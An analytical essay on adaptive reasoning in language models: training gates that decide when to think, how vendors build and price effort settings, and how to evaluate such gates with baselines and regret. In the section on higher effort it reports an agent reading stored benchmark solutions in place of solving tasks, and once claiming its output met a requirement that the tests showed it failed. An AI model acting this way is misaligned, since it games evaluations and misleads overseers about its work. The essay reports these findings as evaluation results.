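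The reward for a choice is the number of correct answers out of eight in that mode, multiplied by 1.0625 if the model skipped thinking. The method then subtracts the average reward of all attempts in the same mode, across the problems in the batch, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces a choice. Suppose a batch contains three problems:

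| Problem | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking | Gain | Advantage of skipping | Advantage of thinking | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 points | 1.22 | 0.71 | Skip |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 50 points | 0.00 | 0.71 | Think |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 25 points | −1.22 | −1.41 | Skip |

The training direction assumes a gate that starts with even odds of thinking or skipping. The first two results are sensible, but on the third problem training favours skipping even though the model sometimes succeeds with thinking and never without it. This happens because the advantage measures how well the model does on a problem compared with other problems in the same mode. Problem 3 is unusually hard in both modes, but its difficulty stands out slightly more among the attempts with thinking, so thinking gets the lower score. By Kim and colleagues'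 own criteria, it is a hard problem, for which they consider thinking preferable.

The reward therefore depends more on how easy a problem is relative to the rest of the batch than on how much thinking helps. If thinking raised accuracy by 25 points on every problem in the batch, the two advantages would be equal on each problem and the gate would learn nothing from the gain. The bonus for skipping has no effect either, because multiplying every reward in a mode by 1.0625 raises the average and the standard deviation by the same factor. Standardising within each mode keeps the scores comparable when one mode succeeds much more often, but it also removes the size of that difference, which the gate needs in order to choose between them. Comparing the two modes on the same problem would avoid both faults.

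The results for Qwen3-8B show how much the gate learned. The fifth column gives the accuracy expected from a model that thinks as often as the gated one but on randomly chosen questions.

| Test | Never thinking | Always thinking | Share with thinking | Random choice | Trained gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.1% | 96.6% | 25.0% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 25.4% | 74.4% | 56.4% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
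| AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 64.8% | 53.1% | 44.2% | 42.5% |

On MATH-500, the gate clearly picked out questions on which thinking helped. The model also thought on half as many questions as it had after the first stage of training, with the same accuracy. On AIME, the gate did no better than chance. The accuracies for never and always thinking come from the model before training, but forcing the trained model into each mode changed its average accuracy by only about a point. By the same calculation, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was close to chance on two of the tests and 5 points below it on the third, while Exaone4-1.2B was 4 to 5 points above chance on all three.

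Kim and colleagues also used forced-mode comparisons with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to classify the gate's mistakes on MATH-500. The model skipped thinking when the probability the gate assigned to skipping was at or above a threshold.

| Threshold for skipping | Skipped | Thought | Reported harmful skips | Reported errors that skipping would have avoided | Reported errors in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
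| 75% | 62 | 438 | 4 | 77 | 0 |
| 70% | 155 | 345 | 16 | 73 | 0 |

One of the harmful skips was on a question about the number of ways to arrange the letters of MISSISSIPPI. The model immediately answered 11!, which would be correct if all eleven letters were different, but when it thought, it divided to account for the repeated letters and got 34,650. Thinking was harmful on a question about the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10. The model's immediate answer was 55, which is correct, but when it thought, it started using the formula for a sum of squares.

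The researchers conclude that the gate errs on the side of caution, but their counts are unreliable. The counts equal the total number of wrong answers in each mode, which would be right only if the other mode would have corrected every mistake. In that case, a perfect gate would have raised this small model's score from 84% to 100%, although the model scores about 67% without thinking and 83% with it. One of the examples given with the counts is a question that the model got wrong in both modes. In the researchers' training data, the larger Qwen3-8B also failed in both modes on 43% of the hard problems.

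The counts still show that at most 4 of the 62 skips at the higher threshold and 16 of the 155 at the lower one were harmful. Lowering the threshold moved 93 questions from thinking to skipping and produced eight more wrong answers in total, so thinking raised accuracy on those questions by about 8.6 percentage points. The table doesn't measure wasted thinking because it leaves out questions that the model answered correctly after thinking.

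### A gate stores an average

The rule for a single prompt assumes that the gate can learn how much the model gains from thinking on that prompt, but training gives it too little information to do so. AdaptThink makes 16 attempts at each problem, about eight in each mode. If the model is right 90% of the time in both modes, the difference between two sets of eight attempts has a standard error of 15 points, three times the threshold the gate is supposed to apply. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,800 attempts in each mode.

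The gate can learn a small difference only by combining evidence from many prompts. Because the gate responds to the model's internal representation of a prompt, an update on one prompt also changes its choice on every prompt with a similar representation. For a group of prompts that it can't tell apart, the gate earns most by thinking if:

average gain in the group > λ × average extra tokens in the group

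So the gate stores an average over prompts it can't tell apart. *Thinkless* includes examples from both ends of the gate's range on MATH-500. The model had almost no chance of thinking on a straightforward computation, and was certain to think on a question that depended more on understanding and logical reasoning. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the gate is well calibrated, but the examples would look the same if the gate had only learned which kinds of question tend to need thinking.

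High accuracy on prompts where a model skips thinking is equally ambiguous. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to choose between answering as fast as possible, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. It used 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model was more accurate in the two shorter modes than in the long one. The researchers reasonably conclude that it sorts problems by difficulty, which is different from sorting them by how much thinking would help.

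The average gain from thinking also depends on which prompts the developers include in training. Suppose thinking takes 2,000 extra tokens at $20 per million and a correct answer is worth $1. Thinking then has to raise accuracy by at least 4 percentage points to cover its cost. In a group of 100 prompts that look alike to the model, thinking adds 60 points on five and nothing on the rest. The average gain is 3 points, so the gate learns to skip thinking on all 100. If the developers had included ten of the prompts that benefit instead of five, the average gain would have been 6 points and the gate would have learned to think on all 100.

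Kim and colleagues chose a mixture with equal numbers of easy and hard problems and left out problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time even with thinking. This keeps training stable but gives the gate almost no examples of problems it should give up on. They acknowledge that the gate's confidence is sensitive to the mixture.

Training on one subject limits the gate in a similar way. AdaptThink, Thinkless, When2Think and root-token optimization all used mathematics problems for training. On coding and graduate-level science questions, Kim and colleagues' Qwen3-8B scored 45.4% while thinking on 61% of questions. Thinking on a random 61% would have given about 46.5%, since the trained model scored 35.0% when it never thought and 53.8% when it always did. The model still thought on some questions and not others, but its ability to pick the right ones apparently didn't carry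 over to the new subjects.

A finer representation of the prompt can't recover information that the prompt lacks. *MetaCtrl* (2026) notes that the input alone gives limited evidence of how much computation a particular model will need, and that the need may change once the model has found a promising approach. A gate that decides on the first token has to base its choice on the average over everything that might happen next. For the same reason, a rare prompt that resembles a large group of easy ones is treated like them.

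## Effort settings and the price of thinking

The rewards in the last section train a model with a single price of thinking. Users want different prices, so most developers let them choose through an effort setting. In theory, the setting should change only the price, and the model should decide how much to think on each prompt given that price.

The best stopping point on the smooth curve that Horvitz and Breese used is ln(k/p)/k tokens, where k sets how fast the chance of a correct answer rises and p is the price of a token as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. The model has an even chance of being right after 69 tokens on an easy question with k = 0.01, and after about 3,500 on a hard one with k = 0.0002. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, and raising the effort cuts the price from $20 to $2 per million tokens.

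| Question | Best length at $20 | Best length at $2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 621 tokens | 852 tokens | 37% |
| Hard | 11,513 tokens | 23,026 tokens | 100% |

A tenfold price cut should therefore add about 230 thinking tokens on the easy question, 11,500 on the hard one, and none on a question the model can't solve.

### How developers create the settings

The published recipes differ a good deal, and only some of them involve a price per token.

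| Model | What the user sets | What produces the effect | Cost of one more token |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Low, medium or high | Undisclosed training | Unknown |
| Qwen3 | A token limit | Software interrupts the thinking | Zero up to the limit, then no more tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4 | One of three modes | A different length penalty for each mode | Depends on unpublished penalties |
| Kimi K3 | Low, high or max | A penalty for exceeding the problem's budget | Zero up to the budget, then prohibitive |
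| Inkling | A number from 0 to 1 | A charge per token that falls as the number rises | The same for every token |

OpenAI hasn't published how it trained gpt-oss to respond to the effort keywords in its system prompt. Raschka describes two likely methods. A developer could penalise length more heavily during reinforcement learning when the prompt asks for low effort, or fine-tune the model on examples with reasoning of the intended length for each keyword. This fine-tuning teaches the model a typical length for each keyword, without weighing length against correctness.

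Qwen3 accepts a token limit on its working. When it reaches the limit, the software inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and the model answers from what it has written so far. According to Raschka, Alibaba didn't train the model to do this, and the ability emerged after the training stage that mixed examples with and without working. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, interrupted Qwen3-14B in a similar way on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. It got 50.4% right without thinking, 60.0% with a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048 and 76.6% with 8,192, almost the same as without a limit (76.8%). When the limit was only stated in the prompt, its size had little effect on length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the median length was about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a stated limit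 of 16,384.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each mode of its V4 models, using different length penalties and context windows during reinforcement learning. It then distilled the specialists into a single model by training that model to imitate them all. The top mode also adds an instruction to the system prompt that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." As with gpt-oss, the wording works only because the model was trained to respond to it. A later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, allows finer control through an effort number between 1 and 100 in its prompt template, which *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces.

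For Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot AI estimated a token budget for each training problem. In Raschka's account, a correct answer to a simple checkable problem scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer that exceeded the budget scored −1. Moonshot first trained specialists with large budgets for the max setting, then lowered the budgets to produce the high and low settings. Doing this for general tasks, general agents and coding agents produced nine specialists, which Moonshot distilled into one model.

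A budget creates different incentives from a price. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, and the model would be right 50% of the time if it answered at that point and 90% of the time after another 1,000 tokens. At $20 per million tokens, the extra thinking costs two cents and adds 40 cents of value. Under the K3 reward, answering at 2,000 tokens earns 0.5 on average and continuing earns −1, so the model should answer. The reward also gives the model no reason to stop before 2,000 tokens on a problem it can solve in 200.

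Training with a budget need not limit a model's thinking on hard problems. Moonshot trained its earlier K2.5 model in alternating phases with and without a budget, and applied the budget only to problems that the model already solved often enough. Raschka reports that this cut tokens by 25% to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, comes closest to the theory. During reinforcement learning, the system message included an effort value between 0 and 1, which determined the penalty for each token. Raschka suggests that the reward was probably correctness minus λ(e)T, where e is the effort value, but the company hasn't published the formula. If he is right, a model trained this way should learn to allocate its tokens at each penalty level, within the limits on what a gate can learn.

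### What higher effort adds

The most detailed test of these settings is *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026). Several of the researchers work at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models. They ran eight models at several effort levels: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They left out the max setting of the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it was too expensive.

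Two benchmarks required a single answer to each question. Each model attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2026 ten times and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond four times. The other two tested agents, which call the model repeatedly while they use a computer. These were Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks, and a set of 44 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each agent task only once per effort level.

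The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol. The SWE-Bench Pro scores come from a version of the benchmark that removes each project's edit history, because the original history sometimes contained the solution.

| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
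| Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

Most of the gain came from going from no thinking to some thinking. On the agent benchmarks, differences of a few points between the higher settings mean little, since a score of 59.1% on 44 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Inkling's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. A model that responds correctly to a high penalty on thinking can always choose not to think, so it shouldn't be far less accurate at low effort than with thinking off. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Inkling solved 18.2% at low effort and 63.6% with thinking off. It also did worse at low effort on Terminal-Bench (31.5% against 42.7%) and the corrected SWE-Bench Pro (25.0% against 43.2%). One possible reason is that its training penalized every token it generated,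 so low effort may have discouraged it from finishing long tasks as well as from thinking.

Sun and colleagues also found that models often failed tasks at a higher effort level that they had solved at a lower one. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high. Between their lowest and highest levels, all eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

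Chance alone would produce many of these losses. Suppose a model solves 20 of the 89 tasks half the time and gets the same result every time on the rest. On average, a second run at the same setting would fail five tasks that the first run solved and solve five that it failed. To test for this effect, the researchers analysed published runs of five of the models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four attempts at each effort level. Every model lost at least one task at each step up in effort, but at rates comparable to chance. Sun and colleagues therefore don't claim that higher effort lowered the probability of success on those tasks. A user who pays for higher effort may still miss some results that lower effort would have produced.

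Two other studies measured how much accuracy the top settings add relative to the tokens they use. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared benchmark results across models and effort levels. The last column of the table is derived from that paper's efficiency scores.

| Change in effort | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | +1.5 points | 5.9 times as many |
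| | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | +2.3 points | 2.3 times as many |
| | LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.5 points | 3.3 times as many |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond (science) | −1.7 points | 2.7 times as many |
| | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +2.4 points | 1.6 times as many |

GPT-5.2 increased its tokens by the largest factor on MMLU-Pro, although Wani and colleagues found that thinking helps least on tests of knowledge. A cut in the price of thinking should have increased tokens least there. The small losses could be chance. The study's efficiency score, the gain in percentage points divided by the factor by which tokens increased, isn't a good guide to whether thinking is worth its cost. A five-point gain gets the same score whether the model goes from 100 tokens to 500 or from 10,000 to 50,000. At $20 per million tokens, the first increase costs less than a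 cent and the second costs 80 cents.

In Grayzel (2026), *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and at high effort. It used about 2,400 thinking tokens per proof at the default and 10,400 at high, but its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the human graders' 84% of the time at both settings. The total cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61, or 11 cents more per proof, with no gain in agreement. The smaller gpt-oss-120b improved from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest. On the agent tasks in *Claw-Eval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more than 23 points from a higher budget. Higher effort may therefore be worth paying for on one task but not on another, even with the same model.

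Some results do fit the theory. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), high effort raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the questions that people found hardest, but made no clear difference on the easiest third. The length of the model's reasoning tracked human response times about equally well at low and high effort.

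### Spending more on tasks that need less

To isolate the effect of effort on cost, Sun and colleagues compared only tasks that a model solved at every effort level. In the most extreme case, the average cost of these tasks at the highest level was 42 times the cost at the lowest. From low to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, the cost rose 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol and threefold for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task.

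The repeated runs on DeepSWE support this finding much better than they support the losses. Average cost rose with every step up in effort for all five models. From low to extra high, it rose by a factor of 4.2 to 5.2 for Sol, Terra and Sonnet 5.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves like a fixed multiplier on computation, whereas Hu and Wang had concluded from tests on short puzzles that it acts mainly as an upper limit. A price on thinking would behave differently from either. On the easy question at the start of this section, quadrupling the tokens would require cutting the price by a factor of 125 million, though that figure depends on the smooth curve. Some extra checking is reasonable, because a model can't know in advance that it will succeed. But Claude Sonnet 5's checking on Terminal-Bench rose mostly on tasks that didn't need it. Going from low to top effort raised the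 average number of checking steps from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, and only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

Much of the extra cost came from input tokens. An agent sends its accumulated history to the model on every call, so each additional call makes the later ones more expensive. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol always solved, the number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and the charge for input tokens rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

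Turning thinking off could raise the cost for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, which made running it without thinking 4.6 times as expensive. A gate that counts only the thinking tokens at each step would leave out this saving, because a little early thinking can prevent much of the later trial and error.

Higher effort also changed how the agents worked. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol read the stored solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. Its score at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1% in the corrected version, so part of the apparent gain from effort came from finding the answer instead of working it out. More checking didn't always help. On one task, Sol reported in its most thorough run that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test for that requirement,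 while its low-effort run passed.

The effort setting had a simpler effect on gpt-oss. It seems to have changed mainly when the model stopped, as a price on thinking should. Carlon and colleagues found that finished reasoning at low or medium effort led to the correct answer 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more often than high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. At a limit of 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from finishing sooner, since runs that were still unfinished differed little between settings. A user who chooses high effort and then interrupts the model may get a worse answer than low effort would have given.

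### Choosing a level before or after trying

A model that allocates tokens poorly within an effort level might still pick the right level for each task. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing each model a task description and asking it to choose the lowest level at which it would succeed. The prompt explained that longer thinking costs money and takes time, often decides the outcome on hard tasks and "buys nothing" on easy ones. The models chose at low effort, except GLM-5.2, which has no low setting and chose at high effort.

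The models' choices of effort level were not consistently better than random assignment. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, for example, Kimi K3 matched random assignment's 79.5% success rate at 3.1% lower cost. A hypothetical router that always picked the cheapest successful level did much better, though part of its advantage comes from knowing which single runs happened to succeed. The experiment shows that the models couldn't state the right level in advance, but it doesn't directly test a trained gate, which may respond to prompt features the model can't report.

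A policy called naïve laddering worked better. It starts at the lowest effort level, checks the result, and tries again from scratch at the highest level only if the first attempt failed. The researchers calculated its results from existing runs and counted the cost of both attempts whenever there was a retry. Compared with always using the highest level, the median cost saving across the models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it was cheaper for four models and more expensive for the other four, but all eight solved more tasks. Sol's success rate there rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%.

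Laddering solved at least as many tasks as the highest effort level for every model and benchmark, but the calculation guarantees this because it counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeded. The savings are the informative result. If tasks cost about the same, laddering is cheaper whenever the low-effort cost, as a fraction of the top-effort cost, is below the low-effort success rate. For example, a low level that costs 40% as much and solves 76% of tasks brings the average cost down to 0.40 + 0.24 = 64% of the top-effort cost.

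A fairer comparison gives every policy two attempts. The researchers did this with the DeepSWE runs:

| First attempt, then retry after failure | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | Cost per task | Claude Sonnet 5 solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 | 43.8% | $3.81 |
| Low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 | 59.0% | $10.99 |
| Extra high, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 | 64.2% | $17.61 |

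Starting at low effort lowered Sol's success rate by about three points and saved 37% of the cost. The two extra-high attempts cost $2.24 more for 3.1 more points, so they are the better choice if a solved task is worth more than about $72.

Laddering doesn't require predicting the gain from thinking, because a failed check shows that the quick attempt was wrong. But it needs a reliable check from outside the model. Software tests can provide one, but someone who asks a factual question usually has no independent way to tell that the quick answer is wrong.

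### Who sets the price

All these comparisons use the provider's list prices. The user also spends time waiting, which Sun and colleagues add to the bill:

full cost = bill + wN/(3600r)

Here w is the user's hourly wage, set at the American average of $33.54, N is the number of tokens generated, and r is the number the model generates per second. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol always solved, including waiting time raises the average cost at extra high effort from $1.24 to $4.62. Waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the full cost across the agent comparisons.

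Including the cost of the user's waiting time can change which policy is cheaper. On Terminal-Bench, laddering cost 8.2% more than the highest effort level for GPT-5.6 Luna before waiting was included, but 5.1% less afterward. Laddering's saving rose from 4.8% to 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra and fell from 30.5% to 19.6% for Kimi K3. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the model works, which overstates the cost of tasks left running in the background, though it also leaves out delays from queues and tools.

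The provider's own cost can be far below the price it charges. Wani and colleagues, who work for the computer maker Lenovo, measured the cost of running open models on a server with eight Nvidia chips. Spread over five years, the server costs $0.00633 per second. It generated 44,400 tokens per second with Qwen3.5-397B, or $0.142 per million tokens, compared with $3.60 from a cloud provider. For the six models they tested, the cloud price was 2 to 26 times the server cost. The server costs are probably close to a lower limit, because they assume that the server is always busy and Lenovo sells such servers.

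The three costs lead to very different budgets. Suppose Qwen3.5-397B answers a question with k = 0.0005, which gives it an even chance of being right after about 1,400 tokens. It writes 100 tokens per second, so the user's waiting time is worth $93 per million tokens. The table gives the best length for correct answers worth $1 and $10.

| Cost that counts | Price per million tokens | Best length, $1 answer | Chance correct, $1 answer | Best length, $10 answer |
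|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the server | $0.14 | 16,333 tokens | 99.97% | 20,938 tokens |
| The user's bill | $3.60 | 9,867 tokens | 99.3% | 14,473 tokens |
| The bill and waiting | $96.77 | 3,284 tokens | 80.6% | 7,890 tokens |

If the answer is worth only a dollar, someone watching the screen should accept a four-in-five chance of a correct answer after 33 seconds. If the question is part of an overnight job, the same person should let the model work for 99 seconds. The prompt may be identical in both cases, so the model can't distinguish them unless the effort setting indicates which one applies.

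The provider decides how to weigh accuracy against computation for everyone who keeps the default effort setting. Kimi (2026) launched K3 with max effort as the default and added the lower levels later. In tests by Sun and colleagues, K3 solved 70.5% of tasks on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro at max and 54.5% at low, so the default was a good choice there. It was doubtful for Terminal-Bench, where K3 solved 73.0% at max and 77.5% at low.

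The provider's incentive also depends on how it charges. A company that bills by the token earns more when the model thinks longer, but one that sells a flat monthly subscription pays for every extra token itself, so it gains from shorter thinking as long as customers don't notice worse answers. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, economists' term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been needed. A user who gets a correct answer can't tell whether a lower effort level would have produced it too.

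They want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each level controls. A published price for each level, in dollars per million tokens, would let users match the setting to their own costs, but none of the recipes above includes one. Even with Inkling's setting, a number between 0 and 1, a user can't tell whether 0.8 means that a correct answer is worth ten cents or ten dollars.

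## Testing whether a model's choice matches the gain from thinking

An effort setting can at best determine how large a gain a model should require to justify thinking. Testing whether the model then thinks on the right prompts requires comparing the result of its choice with what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

### What a valid test needs

A valid test runs the same model on the same prompt with thinking forced on and with thinking forced off. Comparing a thinking model with a separate non-thinking model doesn't work, because the two may differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues counted misrouted prompts by rerunning only the questions that a gated model got wrong, which misses all the wasted thinking.

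The comparison also has to use the conditions in which people use the model. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test, with total output limited. At 512 tokens, the model got 93.1% right without thinking and only 56.9% with it, because most of its thinking hit the limit before it reached an answer. When it finished within the limit, it was right 99.0% of the time. Thinking caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens. The gain from thinking on the same problems was therefore −36 points or about zero, depending on the output limit.

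One run in each mode is too few to show which mode is better on a question. Suppose a model is right half the time on every question, whether or not it thinks. Thinking doesn't help, and no gate that chooses between the modes can score above 50% on average. But if a researcher runs each question once in each mode and credits a perfect gate with every question that either run solved, the gate appears to score 75%. With 16 runs in each mode, picking the mode with more successes and scoring it on the same runs still gives 57%. The bias disappears if the researcher uses some of the runs to pick the better mode and the rest to score it.

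*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled 16 reasoning traces per question from each of six models. Depending on the model, 41% to 74% of the thinking came after accuracy peaked, and final accuracy was 6 to 13 points below the peak. Both quantities varied substantially between samples for the same model and question. Some of the drop may be an artefact, since the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

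The test also needs a stated price for thinking, and it must include the cost of every signal the gate uses. Some methods have a model attempt a problem several times in parallel and continue only if the attempts disagree. Disagreement may be informative, but the user pays for all the attempts.

Finally, the evaluation should include four baselines. Always thinking and never thinking show whether having a gate is useful. Random allocation uses the same thinking budget on randomly chosen prompts, so it shows whether the gate picks prompts better than chance. An oracle, which always makes the better choice, shows how much the gate could still improve.

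Nie and colleagues compared several routers this way on GSM8K, each turning on thinking for 11.2% of the problems. Never thinking scored 87.5%, random allocation 85.0%, the best router 90.9% and the oracle 95.8%. Random allocation did worse than never thinking because of the tight output limit. The best router closed a little over half the gap between random allocation and the oracle, so it was picking out problems on which thinking helped.

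### Regret

Regret is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice the gate made, averaged over prompts:

regret = (1/n) Σ [ max(V_think, V_skip) − V_chosen ]

V_skip is the chance of a correct answer without thinking, multiplied by the value of a correct answer. V_think is the chance of a correct answer with thinking, multiplied by the same value, minus the cost of thinking. The table applies these formulas to ten prompts with invented accuracies. A correct answer is worth $1 and, for simplicity, thinking always takes 2,000 tokens, which cost 4 cents at $20 per million. The gate turns on thinking whenever a prompt looks hard.

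| Prompt | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking | Net value of thinking | Best choice | Gate's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name a capital city | 99% | 99% | −4¢ | Skip | Skip | 0 |
| 2. Convert miles to kilometres | 99% | 99% | −4¢ | Skip | Skip | 0 |
| 3. Spell a common word | 99% | 99% | −4¢ | Skip | Skip | 0 |
| 4. Give the date of a holiday | 99% | 99% | −4¢ | Skip | Skip | 0 |
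| 5. Familiar puzzle without its usual catch | 90% | 50% | −44¢ | Skip | Skip | 0 |
| 6. Convert a rise of 10 °C to Fahrenheit | 10% | 50% | +36¢ | Think | Skip | 36¢ |
| 7. Competition problem | 40% | 90% | +46¢ | Think | Think | 0 |
| 8. Logic puzzle | 50% | 80% | +26¢ | Think | Think | 0 |
| 9. Factor a 600-digit number | 0% | 0% | −4¢ | Skip | Think | 4¢ |
| 10. Predict a stranger's survey answer | 60% | 62% | −2¢ | Skip | Think | 2¢ |

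The gate's regret adds up to 42 cents, or 4.2 cents per prompt. The baselines compare as follows.

| Policy | Accuracy | Thinking cost per prompt | Net value per prompt | Regret per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 72.8% | 4.0¢ | 68.8¢ | 6.6¢ |
| Never think | 64.6% | 0 | 64.6¢ | 10.8¢ |
| Think on a random 4 of the 10 | 67.9% | 1.6¢ | 66.3¢ | 9.1¢ |
| Gate | 72.8% | 1.6¢ | 71.2¢ | 4.2¢ |
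| Oracle | 76.6% | 1.2¢ | 75.4¢ | 0 |

A simpler measure is the share of prompts on which the gate makes the best choice, which is 70% here. It counts the harmful skip on prompt 6 and the slightly wasteful thinking on prompt 10 as equally bad, although the first loses 18 times as much, so regret is the better guide to how serious the remaining mistakes are. *RouteGoT* (2026) reports both measures for a system that splits a question into parts and chooses how much computation to use on each. On a set of questions that require combining facts, its router made the best choice only 40.0% of the time, against 21.8% for the strongest alternative, and its mean regret of 0.087 was also the lowest.

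Regret depends on the price of thinking. If thinking costs ten times as much, or 40 cents per prompt, skipping it on prompt 6 no longer adds regret, because thinking there gains 40 cents and costs 40. The best choice is then to think only on prompt 7, and the gate's regret rises to 8.8 cents per prompt because it also thinks on prompts 8, 9 and 10. The same choices can be good at one price and bad at another, so a test can't be used to judge them unless it states the price.

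### Saving tokens without losing accuracy

Researchers often present a gate as successful if it uses fewer tokens than always thinking and is about as accurate. The gate in the example meets this standard, with 60% fewer thinking tokens and the same accuracy. But the accuracies match only because the gate avoids the loss from thinking on prompt 5 and misses an equally large gain on prompt 6. If it had thought on prompt 6 instead of prompt 9, it would have used the same number of tokens and been right 76.8% of the time.

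A gate that chooses at random can pass an accuracy test if thinking helps on only a few prompts. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and thinking raises the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points on 20 of them and does nothing on the rest. A gate that skips thinking on a random 70% of prompts saves about 70% of the thinking tokens and loses seven correct answers on average, which lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. That drop is well within the margin of error of most tests, although the gate has lost 70% of the benefit of thinking.

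A model can also save computation by skipping thinking that hard problems need. For example, the Exaone4-1.2B model that Kim and colleagues trained thought on about a quarter of MATH-500 problems and a slightly smaller share of AIME 2024 problems. Compared with always thinking, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on MATH-500 and by 20 points on the harder AIME problems. An average over mostly easy problems would hide most of that loss.

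Some studies don't record enough to show whether a model thinks on the problems where thinking helps. The small model that Kassenaar and colleagues trained stayed within one to two points of the original model's accuracy while using 4.2 times fewer tokens on GSM8K, 1.7 times fewer on MATH-500 and 1.1 times fewer on AIME. The savings are largest where the problems are easiest, which is encouraging. But their logs for these tests don't record which mode the model chose for each problem, so they inferred the choices from average length. Average length can show that the model treats GSM8K differently from AIME, but not that it picks the right problems within either.

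Combining tests of different difficulty makes this confusion worse. The Qwen3-8B model that Kim and colleagues trained averaged 62.0% over its three mathematics tests. A gate that thought equally often overall, but chose at random when to think, would have averaged 59.2%. A random gate that also matched the trained model's rate of thinking on each test would have averaged 61.5%. So 2.3 points of the trained model's 2.8-point lead over the first gate came from thinking more often on the two AIME tests than on MATH-500, which requires only recognising a harder kind of competition.

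*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most varied comparison of switching methods so far. It tested six open models with between 2 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters and included always-think and never-think baselines, but reported only accuracy and tokens. The table shows its results for Qwen3.5-9B with a router that used the model's own judgment of how hard each question was, made before answering. The random allocation column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the accuracy expected from mixing thinking and non-thinking modes at random while using as many tokens as the router did.

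| Test | Always think | Never think | Random, same tokens | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 86.8% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 53.3% | 68.9% | 73.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 54.5% | 53.0% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.6% | 35.9% | 22.9% | 29.9% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 23.5% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 29.2% |

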